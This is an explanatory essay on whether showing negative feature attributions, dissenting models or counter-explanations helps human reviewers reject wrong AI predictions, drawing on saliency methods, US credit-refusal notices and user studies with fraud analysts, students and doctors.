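Selvaraju and colleagues used a ReLU in Grad-CAM to remove negative values because a region that lowers the score for one class probably belongs to another class in the picture. They also found that the maps were worse at locating the object without it. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog may count against "cat" even though "cat" is a correct label. Leaving the dog off the map helps someone who wants to find the cat.

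This is a good reason when a picture can contain several correct answers and the user wants to locate one of them, but a poor one when only one answer can be correct, as with a payment that is either fraudulent or honest. Selvaraju and colleagues also recognised the value of opposing regions. In the same paper, they reversed the sign of the gradients to map the regions whose removal would make the network change its answer.

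Both positive-only maps and signed maps of the winning class can also miss evidence against other classes. Bassi and colleagues study networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. These networks often rely on shortcuts in the image background, because the X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from different hospitals than the others. A background mark might favor COVID-19 by lowering the logits of the other classes while leaving the COVID-19 logit unchanged.

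Suppose the logits are 2 for COVID-19, 3 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy. A hospital's label in the corner then lowers the pneumonia logit to 1. The probability of COVID-19 rises from 0.26 to 0.67, and the network may now report a false positive. The map for COVID-19 shows nothing at the label, because the label did not affect that logit. The map for pneumonia shows the label as negative evidence, if the method keeps negative evidence.

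Bassi and colleagues wanted to train networks to ignore the background by penalising any relevance that LRP assigns to it. They concluded that penalising only the z+ maps might not be enough, because the network could still use the background as negative evidence. One of their designs therefore uses two maps, one from the z+ rule and one from the ε rule. Both are computed from all the logits at once.

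They also kept the z+ map because the signed map can mislead when relevance starts from several logits at once. Positive relevance from one class can then cancel negative relevance from another, so the signed map may look blank where the background had a strong influence. The z+ map cannot have this problem, so a positive-only map is useful for checking a signed one, but it does not replace it.

Another of their designs explains a class's log-odds, which depend on all the logits, instead of the class's logit alone. In the example, the label raises the log-odds of COVID-19 by about 1.7, so it would appear on the map as positive evidence. This design may be better for a tool that can show only one map.

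### Would a shorter display be easier to use?

A shorter list takes less time to read, and some users ask for one. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area with no technical knowledge of AI. They used mock-ups of explanations for four tasks: pricing a house, estimating the risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car and learning to recognise birds. All the participants understood feature attributions intuitively, and they chose them 143 of the 248 times they had the opportunity.

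A few participants suggested showing only features with scores above a cut-off. One said this would "reduce the cognitive load". Jin and colleagues also suggest showing only the order of the features at first and giving the scores to users who ask for them.

These comments support hiding small scores, not negative ones. The participant was talking about percentages of importance, which have no sign. Applying the same cut-off to signed scores would remove a −0.9 and keep a +0.1, which is probably not what the participant had in mind. SHAP's 5% threshold, which ignores the sign, is closer to the request. Jin and colleagues also filled in their mock-ups by hand instead of using a real model, and their published results on attributions do not discuss whether people want to see evidence against an answer.

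Simplicity is a stronger reason to leave negative scores out of heatmaps than out of lists. A bar chart needs only one extra bar for a negative feature, but a two-colour heatmap may cover much of the image the user is trying to examine. A tool could put the opposing regions behind a button, as Jin and colleagues suggest for scores. But a reviewer in a hurry may never press it, and she has least reason to press it when she is already inclined to accept the prediction.

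### Are positive scores safer to read?

A feature can get a negative score because the baseline is unsuitable or because the feature corrects for another one. A reviewer can mistake such a score for evidence that a payment is honest, so a designer might hide negative scores to prevent this mistake.

But positive scores depend on the baseline in the same way, and hiding a negative score that corrects a positive one is more misleading than showing it. In the earlier holiday example, a customer's high spending scored +3 and the busy shopping day scored −2, because two-thirds of the extra spending was seasonal. A reviewer who sees both scores may misinterpret the −2, but she can tell that something offset the +3. If she sees only the +3, the payment looks three times as suspicious as it should, because the model's total is +1.

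The misunderstandings in Jin and colleagues' interviews also had little to do with negative scores. Some participants assumed the scores described causes, or that the features did not affect each other. One saw that body weight had a higher score than exercise in the diabetes example, and planned to change her diet rather than go to the gym. Another would have concentrated on blood sugar and ignored calories, although the two are related. Removing negative scores would not have prevented either mistake. Jin and colleagues recommend warning users that changing an important feature may not change the real outcome, which applies whether the feature's score is positive or negative.

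Hiding negative scores can still be right if the tool has no defensible baseline or if a feature's effect changes direction, because a reader could do little with the sign. The positive scores are then equally suspect.

### Credit refusals: only the reasons against the applicant

One-sided explanation is well established in US credit law. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant why or tell her that she can ask for the reasons. Regulation B (12 CFR 1002.9) requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal ones. Saying only that she failed to reach the lender's qualifying score isn't enough. The lender doesn't have to mention anything that counted in her favour.

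The official commentary on the regulation sets no number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. For each reason, the lender must name the factor but need not explain how it counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

The duty to give reasons comes from a statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so only Congress can abolish it. The Act has no exemption for complex models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to its regulation under the Act in November 2025, but these concerned discrimination claims and special lending programmes, not the notices.

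Most lenders' models predict default, so default is the positive class. If a lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid, she is a false positive, and the notice shows her only the positive attributions. The lender will probably never discover the mistake, because without the loan she can't prove that she would have repaid it.

A false positive can occur because the lender gave too little weight to a fact in the applicant's favour. Suppose a model has a baseline of −2.0 in log-odds and the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default exceeds 0.5. A late payment adds 1.2, existing debts add 0.9 and a short credit history adds 0.6. Savings subtract 0.3 and income subtracts 0.1. The total is +0.3, which is a probability of 0.57, so the lender refuses.

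Suppose also that the lender recorded her income incorrectly, and her real income would have subtracted 0.8. The total would then have been −0.4, a probability of 0.40, and she would have got the loan. The notice accurately lists the late payment, the debts and the short history. It leaves out income because income counted slightly in her favour, so she has no reason to suspect a mistake. Her credit report is unlikely to help, since credit reports do not normally include income. If the notice had added that her income counted slightly in her favour, she might have asked what figure the lender had used.

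The notices also depend on a baseline. The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a credit-scoring system to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose the applicant got 55 points for her credit history, and the averages are 60 for those who just passed and 50 for everyone. Her credit history is a possible reason for the refusal under the first method, but it counted in her favour under the second, so the lender would not list it.

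Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticise such notices in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They group the notices with counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have led to a different outcome, because both name a few features and withhold the rest. Choosing these features requires judgements that no calculation can settle, such as whether one more year in a job is a bigger change than $5,000 more in income. Whoever makes the choice gains power over the applicant, who cannot see what the lender left out.

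Barocas and colleagues also argue that a feature in a model may not correspond to a clear action, and that an action may affect several features or other parts of a person's life. The refused applicant might use her savings to pay off her debts because the notice listed debts as a reason, without knowing that the savings had lowered her predicted risk. Their criticism is of selective disclosure in general, and they don't specifically call for listing favourable factors, but doing so would help in this case.

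The main argument against fuller notices is that they would reveal more of the model. Barocas and colleagues accept that usefulness and secrecy conflict, because lenders want to protect their models from competitors and from applicants who would game them. Naming two favourable factors without their scores would reveal fairly little, though a lender that sends out thousands of notices might still worry about what somebody could learn by combining them. A bank has no such reason to keep negative scores from its own fraud reviewers.

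## Do reviewers catch more false alarms when they are shown feature attributions?

Experiments so far provide little evidence that feature attributions help reviewers catch more false alarms. People who see attributions next to a model's score judge cases about as accurately as people who see only the score, though they often feel more confident. In two experiments, professional fraud analysts tended to decline fewer legitimate payments when they saw attributions, but the difference could be due to chance. In the more realistic experiment, they also caught less fraud.

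### More confidence without more accuracy

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, covering card payments, two kinds of credit application, pregnancy risks and incomes. For each case, participants saw the model's score and how it ranked among other cases. Most cases also came with a bar chart based on one of eight versions of the Shapley value, while the rest had no explanation, as a control. Participants then answered "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence.

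None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, they multiplied the odds of a correct answer by between 0.76 and 1.19, where 1 means no change. These estimates are imprecise, and the data for the version with the best result are compatible with anything from 0.81 to 1.74. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, that range would mean they were right between 65% and 80% of the time with one, so the experiment does not rule out a useful improvement.

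Three of the versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations. A reviewer who feels more confident without being more accurate may skip the phone call that would have settled the case.

Reviewers' accuracy depended far more on whether the model was right than on whether they saw a chart. For each unit of error in the model's score, on the scale used in the analysis, the odds of a correct human answer fell by 81%. This may be partly because the cases a model gets wrong are also hard for people. But explanations were supposed to help in these cases, and people were mostly wrong when the model was. The accuracy figures also cover all cases, including those with low scores, so the average could hide an effect limited to false alarms.

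### Students judging alerts

Weerts and colleagues used only positive predictions, so their participants had to tell true alerts from false ones, as reviewers do. In their first experiment, 102 students judged alerts from a model that used five facts about a person to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged ten alerts without SHAP scores, then judged the same ten again with the scores.

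Accuracy was 59% without the scores and 61% with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). A further test showed that the true difference was very unlikely to reach five percentage points in either direction, which a non-significant result alone would not show. The scores also did not make the task feel easier, with average mental effort at 4.7 on a nine-point scale without them and 4.8 with them.

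But anyone can read five facts in a few seconds, so an explanation can add little. Students who had already given an answer may also have been reluctant to change it. The second experiment therefore used a model that predicted pupils' mathematics results from 13 features, and it showed each alert only once. The 57 participants, mostly graduate students, saw SHAP scores for half of the alerts.

Weerts and colleagues also expected explanations to help more when people found them reasonable. They asked 20 other students how each fact about a pupil ought to count, and compared the answers with the SHAP scores. Showing the scores had no detectable effect on accuracy, and a closer match with the students' answers made no detectable difference to that effect. The second result is too imprecise to settle much, because the estimates ranged from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them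 by 2.6.

The written comments from the first experiment suggest that students relied most on the facts about the person, then on the model's confidence. They took an explanation that matched their expectations as a sign that the prediction was correct, and when an explanation didn't match, they typically adjusted the model's confidence up or down in their heads. This strategy works only if odd-looking explanations go with wrong predictions, and the hospital X-ray study found that they did not reliably do so.

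Other research that Weerts and colleagues cite suggests that understanding a model differs from catching its mistakes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko found in an experiment that Shapley-based explanations made people better at predicting a model's output. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others found in another experiment that showing people how a model worked made them worse at noticing its mistakes on unusual cases.

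### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

The most direct evidence about fraud comes from two experiments with the same three professional analysts at an online retailer. The retailer's model gives each payment a score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves payments below 500 and declines those above 617, and the analysts review most of the rest. An honest payment in this middle band is in effect a false alarm, so the share of honest payments that the analysts decline measures how often they fail to recognise one.

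In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues first showed the analysts only the details of each payment, then added the model's score, and finally an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest scores regardless of sign, and showed positive scores in red and negative ones in green.

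*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with more payments and a more realistic set-up. It also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

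| Analysts saw | Honest payments declined (Jesus) | Frauds caught (Jesus) | Honest payments declined (Amarasinghe) | Frauds caught (Amarasinghe) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment details only | 15.7% | 35.9% | 18.7% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 19.6% | 25.0% | 12.0% | 49.3% |
| … and SHAP | 12.0% | 31.1% | 10.6% | 38.4% |
| … and TreeInterpreter | 12.7% | 25.6% | 12.1% | 40.5% |
| … and LIME | 10.1% | 27.0% | 8.0% | 38.7% |
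| … and random features | – | – | 10.0% | 38.7% |
| … and irrelevant features | – | – | 9.5% | 29.9% |

Jesus and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of attributions. Compared with the score alone, all three attribution methods reduced the share of honest payments that analysts declined, and none reduced the share of frauds they caught. But the counts are small. Analysts declined about 18 of 92 honest payments with the score alone, and about 15 of 149 with LIME. The statistical test across all the groups was inconclusive.

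In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts shown SHAP or LIME explanations again declined fewer honest payments, but this time they also caught fewer frauds, about 38% instead of 49%. They seem to have become more willing to approve payments in general. An analyst who approved every payment would decline no honest ones without having recognised any false alarms. None of the differences in either measure between real explanations and the score alone was statistically significant.

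This trade would be bad for the retailer. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that declining an honest payment has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases they value at three times the payment. The expected cost for a $100 payment is therefore 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300, because the retailer refunds the cardholder, loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud.

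At the retailer's fraud rate of 15%, 500 reviewed payments include about 425 honest ones and 75 frauds. Going by the table, analysts with LIME would decline 17 fewer honest payments than analysts with the score alone, but miss eight more frauds. If every payment were for $100, they would save $1,360 on honest payments but lose $2,400 more to fraud. Measured losses, which use the real amounts, were also higher with LIME, at 11.6% of possible revenue compared with 8.9% with the score alone, though this difference could also be due to chance.

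The clearest effect of the explanations was to slow the analysts down. A decision took 51 seconds on average with the score alone, about 16 seconds more with SHAP and 14 seconds more with TreeInterpreter. The analysts also felt more confident with an explanation, giving themselves the highest confidence rating for 27% to 36% of decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. Yet they did not pass fewer payments to a senior colleague, which one would expect if they were more certain.

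### Why do the two experiments disagree?

The two experiments differ mainly in the effect of the model's score, not the effect of the explanations. In Jesus and colleagues' experiment, adding the score reduced accuracy from 62% to 51%, and adding explanations brought it back up to between 57% and 60%. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, adding the score increased accuracy from 77% to 82%, and adding explanations left it between 81% and 83%.

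Amarasinghe and colleagues write that Jesus and colleagues, in the earlier experiment, attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations. But Jesus and colleagues report that reviewers were not significantly more accurate with explanations than with the score alone. So both experiments are compatible with explanations having no effect on accuracy.

The results for the score most likely differ because the two experiments had different shares of fraud. Jesus and colleagues selected payments so that half were fraudulent, while Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real share of 15%. Analysts who are used to mostly legitimate payments will approve too many when half are fraudulent. In Jesus and colleagues' experiment, the analysts approved about 77% of payments when they saw the score.

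Accuracy also means something different at the two rates, because someone who approved every payment would be right 50% of the time at the first and 85% at the second. No group in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment reached 85%, although the analysts' work was more useful than approving everything.

Chance may also have contributed. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, which Jesus and colleagues counted as significant because they used a threshold of 0.10. Both teams also showed the payment details first, then the score, then the explanations, so they could not fully separate the effect of each display from the effect of practice. By the later experiment, the analysts had already worked with all three kinds of explanation.

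The later experiment is the better guide for a bank, because it used the real fraud rate and let analysts refer a doubtful payment to a colleague, as they normally can. But it was too small to detect a moderate benefit reliably. Each group had about 425 honest payments, and would have needed about 880 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share declined from 12% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level.

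The setting may also have made it hard for attributions to help. The analysts saw only payments the model was unsure about, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that explanations may be less clear-cut for these than for payments with extreme scores. But human judgement has the most to add in uncertain cases, so a bank can't easily avoid the problem.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts wanted to know how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, and wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant details. They did not ask for more scores. They also missed the regular feedback they get in their normal work, which might have taught them when to trust an explanation.

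### Explanations with no useful content

A small drop in declined honest payments is weak evidence that an explanation helped. Analysts declined 10.6% of honest payments when they saw SHAP scores and 9.5% when they saw fake explanations, which showed features with no bearing on fraud. Something other than the content of the explanations apparently made analysts more willing to approve payments.

The analysts could tell that something was wrong. They rated the available information much lower with fake explanations than with the score alone, although they had the same payment details and score in both cases. Yet they didn't refer more payments to a colleague. The fake explanations came last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by then.

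A placebo also changes how one reads the results of Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They recruited 796 people online, showed them explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices in New York, and asked them to pick the more accurate model. One model was trained on New York listings. The other was less accurate because it was trained on Los Angeles listings. Some participants saw SHAP scores, some saw scores from two simpler kinds of model, and the placebo group saw random numbers presented as scores.

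On one version of the data, people shown SHAP scores chose correctly 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people shown random scores. The SHAP scores themselves can therefore account for only about nine percentage points of the improvement over the 50% expected from guessing.

Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random scores picked whichever model had the smaller error on the listing they were shown. This rule gave the right answer in six of the ten comparisons. On the other version of the data, where the rule worked only half the time, people were right 52.6% of the time with SHAP and 49.5% with random scores.

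This task is closer to a developer's choice between two models than to a reviewer's decision about one alert. However, the charts listed between one and 19 features, and Dinu and colleagues found no sign that the number affected people's choices. This finding gives little support to hiding negative scores just to keep a list short.

Many studies don't test reviewers with the model's prediction alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a trial in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen better with a model's prediction and SHAP scores than with neither. The trial didn't include a test with only the prediction, so it cannot show whether the SHAP scores helped.

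### When the explanation only supports the alert

If an explanation gives only reasons for an alert, anyone reviewing a false alarm has to find the reasons against it themselves. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation*, tested explanations of this kind in software security. Developers sometimes fix a security flaw without announcing it, so users may not realise they need the update. The researchers built a model that flags such updates and writes a sentence about the supposed flaw, including its cause and how an attacker could exploit it.

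These explanations are as one-sided as a list of positive scores, though they are not feature attributions. For example, when the model wrongly flagged an update to a program called OkHttp, it described a flaw that would let an attacker crash the application, but the update had not fixed any such flaw.

Ten students with one to three years of experience in software development or testing each checked six flagged updates, two of which were false alarms. Five students saw the explanations and five did not.

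| | With explanations | Without explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on the four real fixes | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct on the two false alarms | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time on a false alarm | 148 seconds | 139 seconds |

In recordings of the sessions, Sun and colleagues saw students spend extra time on the false alarms working out whether the explanation was correct. They conclude that this form of explanation does not help with false positives and may mislead people. The results fit the first conclusion but do not support the second. The students with explanations were right slightly more often, though none of the differences was significant. With so few students, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

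### Did people use the negative scores?

There is some evidence that reviewers catch more false alarms when they are shown feature attributions. In their second experiment, Weerts and colleagues asked participants to write down why they thought each alert was true or false, and compared how often people mentioned a given feature with and without SHAP scores. For five alerts, the scores seemed to draw attention to a feature.

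| Feature | SHAP score | Mentioned without SHAP | Mentioned with SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher education | −0.08 | 1 of 17 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Paid mathematics classes | −0.01 | 1 of 28 (4%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Number of absences | +0.08 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| Number of absences (another pupil) | +0.04 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Previous failure | +0.05 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |

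Negative scores appear to have drawn about as much attention as positive ones. The −0.08 for higher education was a strong score, since the largest in this data were between 0.07 and 0.11 in size. Weerts and colleagues found no feature that people stopped considering when they saw the scores, so the extra attention did not seem to distract them from other facts.

The differences in the table are probably smaller than they look, because Weerts and colleagues searched many words for large differences and then examined those. Even without allowing for this selection, a gap as large as the one for higher education would arise by chance about one time in eight. Some participants also mentioned a feature only to say that they gave it little weight, so mentioning a feature doesn't mean accepting its score.

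Still, the pattern supports the idea that showing negative scores makes reviewers more likely to consider evidence against a prediction. A fraud reviewer who sees −0.9 next to "long customer history" is probably more likely to think about that history than one who sees only reasons for suspicion. The experiment does not support the further claim that thinking about it leads her to the right answer more often.

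Noticing a negative score can even make an alert more convincing. In the experiment on incomes, one group of students noticed that a capital gain had lowered the model's probability of a high income. They found this counter-intuitive, as SHAP's developers did in their own capital-gain example. They treated the negative score as a mistake by the model and concluded that the probability should have been higher, which made them more inclined to believe the alert.

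None of these experiments can show what the negative scores contributed. Weerts and colleagues, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, and the two teams that worked with the retailer never compared the same chart with and without its negative scores. If negative scores helped people recognise false alarms but positive scores made them trust the alerts more, the two effects could cancel out and the chart would seem to have no effect.

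The wording of an explanation could also hide an effect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed their chart alongside short sentences generated from the scores, such as "Age value of 70 is high". A reviewer can tell from a sentence like this that age mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

A direct test would give all analysts the same alerts, model scores and positive attributions, but show the negative attributions to only half of them. It would have to count both the frauds they catch and the honest payments they decline, because the retailer's analysts improved on one measure and got worse on the other. For the half who don't see negative attributions, the designers would also have to decide whether to leave a gap in their place or fill it with smaller positive ones.

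Such a test would take only about 39 hours of reviewing. Two groups of 880 honest payments, with the usual share of fraud added, come to about 2,070 reviews, and a review with SHAP scores took 67 seconds at the retailer.

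## Does an argument against the AI's answer help people reject it when it is wrong?

A counter-explanation argues against the answer an AI system recommends. In several experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw one. In the most direct test, however, they probably accepted fewer right answers too. Other experiments had better results when they showed people counter-explanations only while their trust in the AI was high.

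### Why one-sided explanations are suspect

An explanation that only supports the AI's answer gives people reasons to accept it whether or not it is right. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expect the same in other fields where judgements have serious consequences and are hard to verify, and fraud review fits that description.

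More acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is right. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Language models may make this worse because they can write a fluent case for almost any answer. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes research in which written explanations led to fewer "productive overrides", where a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. The researchers think people relied on the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

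One-sided explanations do not always have this effect. Vasconcelos and others found that explanations reduced over-reliance when people solved mazes. An explanation of a maze shows the path, so anyone can see whether it leads to the exit. A fraud reviewer can confirm that a device is new, but this doesn't tell her whether the payment is fraudulent.

### A second model that disagrees

Reingold and colleagues compare the user to a judge, who should hear both sides before deciding. They propose getting the other side from a second model. If the two models' predictions for a case differ, the explanation of the second model's prediction is a dissenting explanation.

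They tested the idea on 1,600 hotel reviews. Half were genuine, and the other half came from paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. The first model classified 87% of the reviews correctly, while people in an earlier study got at most 62% right. The second model, a neural network, was right 79% of the time.

Each participant judged the same 20 reviews, which the researchers had chosen from those where the two models disagreed. The first model was right about 12 of them, so the second was right about the other eight. The analysis covered 178 people recruited online, in four groups:

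| Group | What participants saw |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction only | the first model's prediction |
| Supporting words | the prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted |
| Dissent | the same, plus the second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that |
| Both signs | the prediction, with the first model's words for and against it highlighted |

People who saw the dissent accepted significantly fewer of the eight wrong predictions than people who saw only supporting words (p < 0.001). They also reported the least trust in the AI. Accuracy over all 20 reviews did not differ significantly between the groups.

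Reingold and colleagues point out that accuracy would have fallen if the dissent had only made people reject correct predictions. But if accuracy did not change, a loss on correct predictions must have offset the gain on wrong ones.

A further test suggests the same. In the full version of the paper, Reingold and colleagues report that 45 people who judged the reviews without AI were right 61% of the time. The researchers also measured how closely people's answers matched the first model's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.115 for people without AI and about the same for those who saw the dissent, but 0.34 for those who saw supporting words. So the dissent apparently made people go back to their own judgement.

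If accuracy was 61% in both groups and chance alone would produce agreement half the time, we can estimate from these figures that the dissent reduced acceptance of wrong predictions from about 57% to 43%, and acceptance of right predictions from about 73% to 64%. This did not lower participants' accuracy on these 20 reviews, because the model was no more accurate than they were. It would have lowered their accuracy if the model had been much more accurate than they were, as it is on the full dataset.

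The experiment also doesn't show which part of the dissent mattered. Participants learned that another model disagreed and saw its reasons, but no group saw the disagreement without the reasons, so the disagreement alone may have been enough.

### How to produce the disagreement

The two models disagreed on only 10% of the test reviews, so most predictions had no dissenting explanation. Reingold and colleagues tried two ways of training a second model to disagree more often. One adds a term to the error that training minimises:

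(1/n) Σ ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/n) Σ ℓ(g(xᵢ), 1 − f(xᵢ))

Here n is the number of training cases, f is the first model, g is the second, yᵢ is the correct class of case xᵢ (0 or 1), and ℓ measures the error. The first term rewards g for being right and the second for contradicting f. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

The other method trains the second model, g, with a weight of 1 + λ on the cases that the first model, f, got wrong. With λ = 50, disagreement between the models rose from about 9% to 15% of test reviews, while g's accuracy fell from 86% to 83%. The second model corrected about 15 of the first model's 38 errors (40%), but it disagreed with the first model on about 48 of the 320 test reviews, so about two-thirds of its disagreements were wrong.

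With two classes, the less accurate of two models must be wrong in most cases where they disagree. Its disagreement can still be a useful warning. In this example, the more accurate model was wrong on about 32% of the reviews where the two disagreed and about 8% of the rest.

Reingold and colleagues also describe how to get a dissenting explanation for any single case. They train a new model on data that includes the case with the opposite label, and reduce the other data until the model gives the opposite answer. With 320 other reviews, this worked 91% of the time, and the new model was 84% accurate. Their other method is to retrain a neural network on that one case until its answer changes.

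These methods supply an argument for every case, but if a tool can make a second model disagree with any prediction, the disagreement is weak evidence that the first model is wrong.

The argument may not be new either. When the network needed fewer than five rounds of retraining, the most important words before and after overlapped by about 95%. The words that supported the new answer were therefore probably much the same as those that had counted against the old one. If so, a dissenting explanation is close to a list of the first model's negative attributions.

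### Showing the argument only when trust is high

A language model can argue against its own answer, so a second model isn't needed. In a study of fact-checking, Si and others showed people explanations of why a claim might be true and why it might be false. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites this study among those in which counter-explanations led to less over-reliance than explanations that only supported the AI.

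Srinivasan and Thomason asked whether the timing matters. Laypeople with university degrees answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for fictional patients. Simulating the AI in all but the last experiment let the researchers control how often it was right. One version was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately. The other was overconfident and was right 64% of the time.

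Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Among cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, Srinivasan and Thomason measured over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that participants switched to, and under-reliance as the share of right AI answers that they did not switch to.

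Trust made a large difference even without explanations. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The language model GPT-4o wrote the counter-explanations, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong while still saying that it was probably right. One group never saw them, a second always did, and a third saw them only after rating their trust at 9 or 10. When trust was this high, the third group's over-reliance was 10–23% lower than the first group's, and their decisions were 8–20% more accurate. These differences were statistically significant.

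Counter-explanations helped less when people always saw them. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust who always saw counter-explanations did worse than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading an argument closely if it appears every time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a 2025 online study, offers some support, since many of its participants spent little time on the explanations.

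The last experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1, for the science questions. The model answered each question ten times, and its most frequent answer became the recommendation. When a participant's trust was high, the tool showed the reasoning behind the other answer if at least one of the ten attempts had reached it. When trust was low, it showed reasoning for the recommendation.

| | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
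| --- | --- | --- |
| Right AI answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This design shows the opposing case only when the model's outputs contradict each other. Bansal and others earlier tested a similar display, which explained the two most likely answers when the model's confidence was low. Because a counter-explanation appears only when the model is uncertain, seeing one warns the user that the answer may be wrong. Forced disagreement doesn't provide this warning.

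### How strong is the evidence for timing?

The benefit may come partly from slowing people down. In another of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, people with high trust had to wait ten seconds before making their final decision. The wait also improved their decisions, even though they saw no argument against the AI's answer. Reading a counter-explanation takes time too, and the researchers did not compare it with a pause of the same length.

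The comparisons at high trust are also less reliable than they would be in a fully randomized experiment. The researchers randomly assigned who saw counter-explanations, but seeing them could affect who reported high trust, so the people compared may have differed in other ways. Each group had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and few of them made many decisions at high or low trust. When the researchers calculated results person by person, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough of these decisions to include.

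A bank would also have trouble knowing when to show the argument. It could ask reviewers to rate their trust after each alert. This didn't noticeably change people's decisions in the experiments, but reviewers would probably find it tiresome. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from people's past interactions, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and none of the methods reliably identified when trust was high or low.

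Another obstacle is that a bank may not know for weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, whereas participants learned the correct answer immediately. A reviewer would then base her trust on impressions of the model that could be wrong. Showing opposing arguments when two models disagree may be more practical, since the bank can observe the disagreement directly.

### What does it cost when the AI is right?

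The main objection to counter-explanations is that they could also lead people to reject correct answers, and so to rely on the AI too little instead of too much. In the hotel-review experiment, they were estimated to lower acceptance of correct predictions by about nine percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by about 14.

Srinivasan and Thomason found more encouraging results. The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance was 19–36% lower when they showed counter-explanations only when users' trust was high. In at least one of their three settings, this sum fell by more than over-reliance did, so people must also have rejected fewer right answers. This may be because the counter-explanations still endorsed the AI's answer, or because people thought more carefully both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

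Whether dissent is worth showing depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it affected fraud reviewers as it seems to have affected people judging hotel reviews, making them 14 percentage points less likely to accept a false alarm and nine points less likely to accept a true alert. Their accuracy would improve only if more than about 40% of alerts were false. Alert A, with a fraud probability of 0.60, is right at that limit.

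The limit depends on how much each kind of error costs. At the online retailer in the previous section, declining an honest $100 payment costs an estimated $80 and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. At these costs, the same trade would save money only if more than about 71% of the alerts were false. About 85% of the payments in the band that the retailer's analysts review are honest, so dissent might save money there. But this calculation assumes the effect measured in laypeople reading hotel reviews, and experienced analysts may respond differently.

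### Are negative explanations more persuasive?

Nunes and Jannach (2017) reviewed 217 papers on systems that give advice in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*. They report that one study, Swinney's *The explanation facility and the explanation effect* (1995), found negative explanations more influential than positive ones when a decision support system had generated them.

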